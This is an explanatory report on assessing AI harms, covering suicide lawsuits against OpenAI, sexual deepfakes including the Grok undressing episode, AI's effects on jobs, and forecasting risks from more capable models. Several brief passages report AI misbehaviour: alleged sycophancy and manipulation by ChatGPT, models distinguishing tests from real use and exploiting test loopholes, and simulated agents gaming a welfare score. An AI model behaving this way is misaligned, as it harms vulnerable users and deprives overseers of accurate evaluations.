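Doing more good than harm wouldn't excuse avoidable harm either. A company can reduce the bad replies while keeping the good ones, so when deciding whether to release a product, it should compare the product with a safer version as well as with no product.

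### The lawsuits over deaths

Lawsuits describe individual paths to harm in far more detail than surveys do. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the complaint describes conversations that grew friendlier until ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist". The family also alleges that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations but didn't use it. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

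One recent case fits the dependence path less well. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations about life as suffering. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports a further allegation that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If this account is right, assessors can't treat heavy use as a necessary step towards harm, and a daily time limit might not have protected him.

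By 1 December 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court was handling 33 such suits together under Judge Ethan Schulman. He had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that the decision to favour emotional intimacy over safety was a defect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the company's legal responsibility as an open question.

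Other courts are considering related claims. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, but also allege that it builds dependence through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion.

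In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is fair, since a complaint presents one side. Still, the conversations are much better evidence than the doctors had in the bromide case, where nobody outside the conversation saw what the chatbot wrote. They can show that the chatbot encouraged a dangerous thought or failed to respond to a warning, but not what the person would have done after a better reply or with no chatbot at all.

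### Sexual images made without consent

The path to harm from a sexual deepfake is much shorter. A boy copies a photograph from a classmate's social media page and uploads it to a "nudification" tool, which digitally removes her clothes. He sends the result to a group chat. She faces humiliation at school and may be afraid to go back. He can also harm her before sharing anything by threatening to publish the image unless she sends him money or real photographs.

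People could fake sexual pictures of others with editing software long before generative models existed, but it took time and some skill. A tool that needs only a photograph lets many more people commit this abuse. Counting users, the usual measure of reach, can badly understate the risk. If 10,000 people use a tool and each makes images of five others, the tool has 50,000 victims, none of whom chose to use it or accepted its terms.

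Synthetic images can have real victims even though no camera recorded the scene, and for children they can add to earlier abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that AI videos often include real and recognisable child victims. Someone who survived abuse years ago may therefore learn that strangers are making new material of them.

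### What the figures count

Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms from AI-generated intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Two organisations published figures on different things in 2026.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the polling company Ipsos ran nationally representative household surveys in 11 countries, each covering children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or caregiver. At least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes, according to AFP's *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* (2026). In some of the countries, the rate was about one child in 25, or one in a typical classroom.

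The 1.2 million is an estimate scaled up from the samples, and it covers only those 11 countries. It probably misses children who don't know that an image exists and those who were too ashamed or frightened to tell an interviewer. Some children may also have mistaken ordinary editing for AI, or the reverse, since victims can't easily tell the two apart. Such mistakes would affect the estimate of AI's marginal risk more than the estimate of how many children suffered abuse.

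The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts assess and count images and videos individually. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before.

The total is modest, but it includes a large shift to video. Analysts found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, The Independent reported, and 2,230 of the 2025 videos fell into the most extreme category under UK law. If the IWF used the same criteria for both counts, the number of still images must have dropped by about a third. The number of videos in 2025 is alarming, but the percentage increase, more than 26,000%, is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

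The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI images between January and June 2026 than in all of 2025, according to an October notice listed alongside its *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026).

These numbers depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they can rise when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) searches harder. They leave out private messages and images that nobody uploaded, and they don't count victims. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Girls appeared in 97% of the cases, and the age group analysts saw most often was 7 to 10. UNICEF surveyed only children aged 12 to 17, so its surveys would have missed most of the children in that younger group.

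An assessor needs both surveys and counts of files. A survey can show how many children are affected but reveals little about the tools. Counting files can reveal a technical change, such as the arrival of convincing video, long before another survey could.

### The Grok episode

In early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of real women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini. Grok, which xAI had built into the network, edited the pictures and posted the results publicly. The whole path to harm took place on X, so users didn't have to find a specialised tool, save a file or look for an audience.

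Within weeks, the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened formal investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The restriction to subscribers would have reduced the number of abusers and made them easier to identify, but it left the hazard in place for anyone willing to pay. The later restriction addressed the hazard directly. The same business controlled the model, the interface and the place where the images appeared, so it could have added that restriction before release. It could also have predicted, without a four-week trial, that users would abuse a tool that undressed people on request.

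### Known safeguards and open weights

Most steps on the path to harm from a sexual deepfake leave evidence. Someone has the original photograph, the altered image exists, and a platform often has a record of who posted it. Investigators may not be able to identify the model that altered the photograph, but they rarely have to ask whether the image would exist without it. With emotional dependence, the decisive step happens in the user's mind, so even a complete transcript does not establish whether the chatbot caused the crisis, failed to prevent it or was merely in use when it happened.

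The two risks therefore require different work. To assess emotional dependence, assessors need experiments that vary long-term use, but developers have to choose safeguards before the results arrive. Even without those results, developers can easily justify making models flatter users less and respond better to suicidal messages. A ban on emotional conversations is harder to justify because it could take support away from people who have little other help.

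Several known safeguards help against sexual deepfakes. Developers can remove abuse material from training data, refuse requests to undress real people, and check generated images before showing them. Platforms can block copies of known images and act quickly on reports. None of these measures is perfect, but the main question is whether companies adopt them. Regulators can check this by testing the product, without first proving how much psychological damage each image causes.

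Sexual deepfakes are harder to prevent when a model's weights can be downloaded, because a user can run the model on a home computer, switch off its filters, and train it further on photographs of a particular person. The developer's best opportunity to prevent this therefore comes before release, when it can keep sexual material and images of abuse out of the training data so that the model is less able to produce such images. Further training may restore that ability, so an assessor should test the model both in its original form and after someone has deliberately tried to restore it.

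After a model's weights are released, others have to apply the remaining safeguards. Websites can refuse to host versions built for abuse, app stores can reject nudification tools, and payment companies can stop serving the people who sell them. A determined offender with a private copy can get around all these measures, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate probably needs an easy app and a place to share the picture. Making both harder to find could therefore prevent many cases, even though the weights remain available.

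## Jobs, wages and economic disruption

Economic disruption can occur even when a model works properly and nobody misuses it, whereas most of the harms described so far begin with a bad output, such as a wrong date or a fake image. For example, if a model drafts contracts well and thousands of law firms use it, clients pay less for contracts, but the firms may hire fewer trainees.

| Step | What decides whether it happens |
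|---|---|
| A model can do a task | Its ability and reliability on that task |
| Firms adopt it | Price, trust, law, and the effort of reorganising work |
| Firms need fewer workers, or different ones | How much more customers buy at a lower price; what new work appears |
| Hiring and pay change | Whether firms dismiss people, hire fewer or pay less; what other jobs are open |
| Households and public budgets feel it | Savings, benefits, taxes and retraining |

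The effect on public budgets depends on how a country taxes different kinds of income. Suppose AI shifts $8 billion a year from the wages of 100,000 people to company profits. If the government takes 25% of wages and 15% of profits, it loses $800 million a year before paying any unemployment benefits.

### How the same automation can cut or create work

Economists often analyse the middle of this path with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. It treats production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. In its simplest version:

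Total wages = value of output × share of tasks that people do

Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the share of output paid as wages (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so output grows (the productivity effect). People may then take on tasks that didn't exist before, such as checking a model's work, which raises the share again (the new-task effect). If the share falls from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by 11% to keep total wages the same.

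A hypothetical translation industry shows how much AI's effect on jobs depends on customers' response to prices. Each translation takes ten hours at $50 an hour, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost, $500. AI then does four of the ten hours of work for $50 per translation, so the price falls to $350. The number of translations sold is 1,000 × (new price / old price)^(−ε), where ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly customers respond to the price.

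| | Before AI | With AI, ε = 0.5 | With AI, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per translation | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Price | $500 | $350 | $350 |
| Translations per month | 1,000 | 1,195 | 2,041 |
| Human hours per month | 10,000 | 7,170 | 12,246 |

Displacement removes 4,000 hours in both cases. The extra sales add back 1,170 hours if customers respond weakly and 6,246 if they respond strongly. Employment stays level if the elasticity of demand is about 1.4. New tasks can also replace lost hours. If the customers who respond weakly started paying separately for two hours of new work on each translation, such as adapting it for local readers, the total would rise to 9,560 hours.

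Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI. If the AI cost $190 per translation instead of $50, the price would fall only to $490. Human work would drop to about 6,250 hours even with the stronger demand, because translators would lose the same tasks but gain hardly any customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

One industry's headcount also doesn't measure the effect on the whole economy. With weak demand, customers spend about $82,000 a month less on translations and can spend that money on other things. That spending employs other people, perhaps in other towns and with other skills. With strong demand, customers spend $214,000 a month more on translations and have less for everything else.

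Industrial robots show that automation's displacement of workers can outweigh its benefits to employment and wages. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%.

### Exposure and adoption

Most research on AI and jobs starts with an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could help with or do. Eloundou and colleagues produced a widely used set of scores by rating the tasks listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. In one common version, a task counts half if the model would need extra software to do this. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which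 three count fully and four count half, scores 0.5.

That score leaves out the price of the AI, whether firms adopt it and how customers respond, so it doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear. The invented translators have the same exposure whether their working hours fall by 28% or rise by 22%. A 2025 International Labour Organization study, cited in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026), found that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, but that AI is more likely to transform jobs than to replace them.

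Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its Claude models. It links conversations to O*NET tasks and classifies them as "automative" if Claude substitutes for the worker or "augmentative" if it complements the worker. The index bears more directly on job loss, but it covers only one company's users, and Claude does the classification.

Chatbots are already widely used. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, close to half of American workers reported using them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most Danish employers in 11 highly exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives by late 2024. Even where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work. Where employers encouraged use and supplied tools and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily, but only 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

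Firms have been more cautious about agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision and could therefore replace more labour. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting them. Safer agents could therefore speed up job disruption.

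### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) presents some of the most detailed evidence that AI may already be reducing hiring. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (1 − 0.89/1.10), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

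The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to assist their work. Base pay barely diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and stock awards, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

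They call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Two of their checks weaken the case that it did. One adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which halved the difference between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. This result is hard to interpret, because if AI is best at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

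The other check is more worrying because the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points in a large government survey, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records over a similar period. The ADP sample over-represents large firms, so small firms may have hired some of the young people whom large firms didn't.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

If AI caused the fall in young people's jobs, the fall should be largest at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this because they linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and occupation. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters after ChatGPT's release with the change among similar non-adopters. For example, if pay rose by 5% in both groups, the estimated effect of adoption on pay would be zero.

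In Denmark, the estimated effects of chatbots on pay and hours were very close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

Work itself did change. Most chatbot users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces. This is some evidence for the new-task effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

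The Danish and American results could both be right if something other than AI has reduced the hiring of young people, or if AI affects firms that haven't adopted it. Such a firm may leave a junior post empty because it expects AI to do the work next year, or it may hire fewer people because it has lost customers to a rival that uses AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the first effect, and the second would make adoption look better for jobs than it is.

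Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Danish records end in December 2024, before agents that could do long tasks were common. But the gap in the ADP records was already large by then. The Danish study better isolates the effect of adoption within a firm, while the American one better shows what has happened to an age group across many firms.

### Graduates and the missing 1.5 million jobs

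Broader measures mostly show stability. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined whether the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. They found no such decline, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports.

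A measure like this could easily miss the pattern in the payroll records. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The shortfall in their employment therefore equals only about 1% of the jobs in the sample. It would be even harder to see in the occupational mix if firms filled some of those jobs with older workers.

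Two papers from September 2026 reach different conclusions about graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly government survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment figures don't capture the lost income of a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop, and an average over all graduates obscures losses concentrated in a few degrees.

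The largest number in the debate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall from the trend to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, which is consistent with the payroll study.

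The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 even without AI, there would be no gap. The report's evidence on job advertisements is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

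Researchers also disagree about wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's index and found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found nearly the reverse. The decline was steepest among service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so the end of that boom may explain part of it.

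Layoff counts are weaker evidence. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in the US in 2025, up from 4,247 in 2023, according to figures Kandasamy cites. But that is a small share of all layoffs, since American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Employers also choose which reason to announce, and investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than weak sales.

### Interest rates and post-pandemic hiring

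The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and later had more staff than they needed. The Burning Glass report acknowledges that both higher rates and pandemic overhiring could have contributed to the missing jobs.

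Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested these explanations for young workers. The gap changed little when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. But the sensitivity measure is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

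The study also checked whether the gap was only the end of a pandemic boom. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and had returned to that level by November 2022. It then fell about 17 points further, and kept falling after interest rates had stabilised and begun to come down. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped near the 2018–2019 level.

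Remote work is another possible explanation for lower hiring, since it makes beginners harder to train. According to Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and lower hiring. The payroll records don't show this, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

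AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many jobs have been lost to AI overall, and the 1.5 million figure is especially uncertain because it has no comparison group.

Forecasts differ even more. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In September 2026, Anthropic set out three levels of disruption for the US job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) leads with the loss of a fifth of those jobs within four years. In November, US unemployment was 4.0%, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (Gould,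 *A weakening labor market*). These figures don't show that a severe outcome has started, but they don't rule one out later.

### Market concentration and financial instability

AI could also disrupt the economy without replacing workers. If most firms in an industry rely on the same few models, the developers of those models can raise prices once switching has become expensive. A flaw in a shared model could lead every lender that uses it to deny credit to the same small businesses.

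AI could cause financial instability if it earns less than investors expect. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their colleagues write that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. If customers don't pay enough to justify that spending, share prices could fall, lenders could lose money, and companies could stop building data centres and lay off the people who build them. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) described growing questions in November about whether the boom can last. An assessor therefore has to consider economic harm from AI that disappoints investors as well as from AI that works very well.

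### Why assessments of single models handle this badly

For jobs, the marginal risk of a single model can be close to zero or even negative, because rivals sell similar models. Suppose the invented translation agencies use a model that costs $50 per translation, and its developer withholds it to protect translators. The agencies switch to a rival model that costs $60. With weak demand, the higher price reduces sales slightly, and translators lose about 100 more hours of work a month.

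The harm also has the same source as the benefit. Customers in the example save $150 on each translation because it takes less human work. A safeguard against fraud can stop criminals without hurting honest customers, but a safeguard that stopped the model from saving labour would remove the reason to buy it.

There is no agreement on how much economic disruption is too much. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies and found none that set a measurable, enforceable limit. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help select job applicants as high-risk, but a firm can comply with the Act and still eliminate thousands of jobs. The experts who rated unemployment among the risks most likely to stay serious despite mitigation were not asked to set a limit.

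Kandasamy proposes such a limit, based on a score that multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. Because the measures are multiplied, a very low value on one pulls down the whole score. But in a simulation, software agents that learned by trial and error found a way to score well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which defeated the purpose of the score. Setting any such limit also means weighing cheaper goods for many people against lost careers for a few, which is a political choice.

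Finally, the developer controls only the early steps. It decides what the model can do, how much to charge for it and how to advertise it. Employers decide whether to use it to replace trainees or to train them faster, and governments decide how much support displaced workers receive. Kandasamy points out that Denmark and Sweden use robots heavily but have low inequality, and credits their large spending on helping people back into work. The same model could therefore do much more damage in one country than in another.

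### What developers and governments could measure

These are good reasons not to make a jobs forecast a condition of release, but weaker reasons to ask nothing of developers. Governments require large factories to report their emissions, even though no single factory causes climate change, because the total consists of contributions that only the factories can measure. AI developers also know which tasks businesses hand over to their models, how quickly this is changing and what the next model will be able to do. If a company's chief executive predicts mass unemployment, the company has a weak case for calling the subject too speculative to assess.

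Early information matters because some of the damage is hard to undo. A firm that hires no trainees for five years will later lack experienced staff, and people who miss their first step in a career may earn less for many years. A government that knew a year in advance which occupations were likely to shrink could expand training places or change what colleges teach.

Developers could report how much of their models' use in each occupation automates tasks and how much assists people, along with how many business customers they have in each industry. If developers defined automation and assistance themselves, they could make their products look harmless, because some uses fit either category. When a translator corrects a model's draft, for example, that could count as automation or assistance. Common definitions would help prevent this, and a national statistics office could collect the data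 in confidence to protect business secrets.

Governments can measure the later steps. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss, in partnership with the state's employment department. These claims arrive quickly, but they generally don't cover graduates who have never found a job, because eligibility depends on past earnings. The tracker could therefore show little change even if reduced hiring, the main problem seen so far, got worse.

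Payroll records fill this gap, but in the US researchers depend on a private company, ADP, for them. ADP handles payroll for about one in six American workers, according to *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), a note on a public dashboard built from ADP's records. A government could get fuller coverage by asking employers to add job titles to the wage records they already file. Linking those records to surveys of AI use, as Denmark has done, would show whether hiring falls at the firms that adopt AI, at their competitors or at both.

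Even good records can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other causes, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Developers could help by releasing a new agent in stages and using a lottery to decide which business customers get it first. Comparing hiring at early and late recipients would show the effect inside those firms. If the lottery instead selected cities where every firm could buy the agent six months early, the comparison would also capture the effect on adopters' local competitors.

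## Assessing models that are more capable and more widely used

Developers release new models every few months, so a decision made today usually also applies to models that don't exist yet. To extend an estimate of harm to those models, the assessor has to work out which numbers in the estimate will change, and whether a step that now prevents most of the harm will continue to do so.

### Four changes and what they affect

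A new model may be more capable than its predecessor, cost less to run, reach more people, or act with less supervision. These changes often occur together but affect different terms of a harm estimate.

| Change | What it mainly raises | A limit it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | The chance that each step of a misuse succeeds | Victims notice mistakes |
| Lower cost | The number of actors and attempts | Most targets aren't worth the effort |
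| Wider reach | The number of people who see or rely on the outputs | Few people use the model for anything important |
| More independent action | The number of attempts, and the share that nobody checks | A person has to approve each step |

A gradual fall in costs can suddenly remove a limit on harm. Suppose a romance fraudster spends $50 of labour on each target, and 1% of targets send $2,000. The average takings are $20 per target, so the fraudster approaches only people who seem rich. If AI halves the cost every year, approaching ordinary people still loses money after the first year, when the cost is $25, but almost everyone is worth approaching after the second, when it is $12.50. An assessor with data only from the first year might conclude that cost doesn't matter.

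A better model can do more harm than a worse one. Suppose an AI office assistant makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 actions, and an employee who reviews its work catches 90% of these errors, so one action in 10,000 does harm. Its successor makes half as many errors per action, but the employer lets it act without review, so one action in 2,000 does harm. If the successor also takes ten times as many actions, total harm is 50 times as high. The employer probably stopped the reviews because the model had improved.

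### Extrapolating from trends

The simplest way to predict a new model's abilities is to extend the trend from earlier models. This can fail, as it would have with GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that came in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a Cornell University study in which people judged hand-picked fake news articles. They found the articles credible about 66% of the time when the version with 355 million weights wrote them, and about 75% of the time with 774 million. Extending this trend would have given about 83% for the largest version, with 1.5 billion. Instead, the figure levelled off at about 75%, roughly what real New York Times articles scored.

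A trend can also reflect improvements in models but not in the tools used to detect their output. A simple program for detecting GPT-2's text was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. But a detector that OpenAI built from a different language model identified the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. Someone who retrained GPT-2 on other material could make detection harder again.

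Size is also a poor guide because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model do more computing before it answers. In the persuasion experiments, too, later training mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

### Thresholds, margins and forecasts

Developers' frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. These thresholds work best when they are set at the point where a limit on harm would disappear. For romance fraud, this might be when a model can keep up a convincing conversation for a month without human help, since the fraudster would no longer need to pay anyone to write.

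A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may act too late, so it needs a safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 60% on some test. The developer tests every six months, scores can rise by 10 points in that time, and better tools added by users can raise them by another 5. The safeguards should then be ready by the time the model scores 45%. This margin assumes that test scores reflect the model's actual abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

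The developer also needs a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold. If the best current model scores 36% and scores rise by 12 points a year, a model will reach the 60% threshold in two years. But if yearly gains have varied between 6 and 24 points, it could take one to four years. A developer that needs 18 months to build the safeguards should start now, even though its best guess leaves six months to spare.

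### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages can observe some of its effects instead of forecasting them. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and gave outside researchers access to study the risks. A company with a chatbot can instead release it to a small number of users first and then to more.

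The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm. Suppose a model seriously harms one in a million users each month. A month-long trial with a million users would have a 37% chance of producing no cases. With three million users, the chance falls to 5%. At a billion users, the same rate would mean 1,000 victims a month. A trial also helps only if someone notices the harm and reports it, which is unlikely for slow effects such as lost skills.

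Competitors can also make a staged release less effective by publishing similar models before it is complete. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back its largest version.

### How one failure feeds another

Estimates for separate risks can be too low if one harm makes another more likely. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) studies this problem inside AI products. It uses "cascade" for how the parts of a system affect one another and produce combined effects.

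In one hypothetical example, an employee writes to a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about ordinary stress. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem, because the model responded sensibly to its input, and each company sees only its own part of the system.

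Neumann and Singh offer a way of thinking about audits but don't measure how often cascades occur. Their argument still matters for new models, because replacing one part of a system can change how the others behave. Agents that choose their own tools make this harder to test, since the combination may differ each time.

### A loop of job losses, distrust and fake content

Harms can also cascade through society. In one possible loop, people who lose their jobs, or expect to, blame the political system for not protecting them. Propagandists use AI to exploit this grievance, which makes people distrust the system more. They then take less part in politics, so governments do less for people who lose their jobs, and the grievance grows.

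The link from jobs to distrust has the best evidence. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in the UK and the US, participants read that AI would either replace jobs or create them. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI. The effect comes from what people expect, so it could begin before many jobs disappear. However, the experiments compared bad news with good news, so the good news may account for some of the gap. They also can't show whether the effect lasts.

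Propagandists have exploited economic worries about AI at least once, but the worry was about electricity bills rather than jobs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher bills. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting that complaint, though it calls the wider debate legitimate.

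The remaining links rest more on argument than on data. Ferrara argues that cheap production, personal targeting and weak verification reinforce one another and strain trust as a whole. Schön and colleagues describe a similar loop in environmental policy, where disinformation weakens support for regulation and weak regulation lets disinformation spread.

A little algebra shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose each point of distrust leads, after one trip round the loop, to another g points. An initial rise of D then grows to:

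D × (1 + g + g² + …) = D / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.2, the final rise is 1.25 times the initial one, and an assessor who ignored the loop would make a modest error. If g is 0.9, the final rise is ten times the initial one. If g is 1 or more, distrust keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Since g is the product of all the links, halving any one of them halves g. Cutting g from 0.9 to 0.45 reduces the multiplier from 10 to about 1.8. A government could therefore weaken the loop by improving unemployment support, even if it removed no fake videos.

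Nobody has measured g, and some forces counteract the loop. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, but AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. If governments respond to that demand, worry about jobs could lead to better protection instead of deeper distrust.

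### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think that loops like this could eventually lead humanity to lose control of its future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until one further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights. It is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate the probability of such a collapse.

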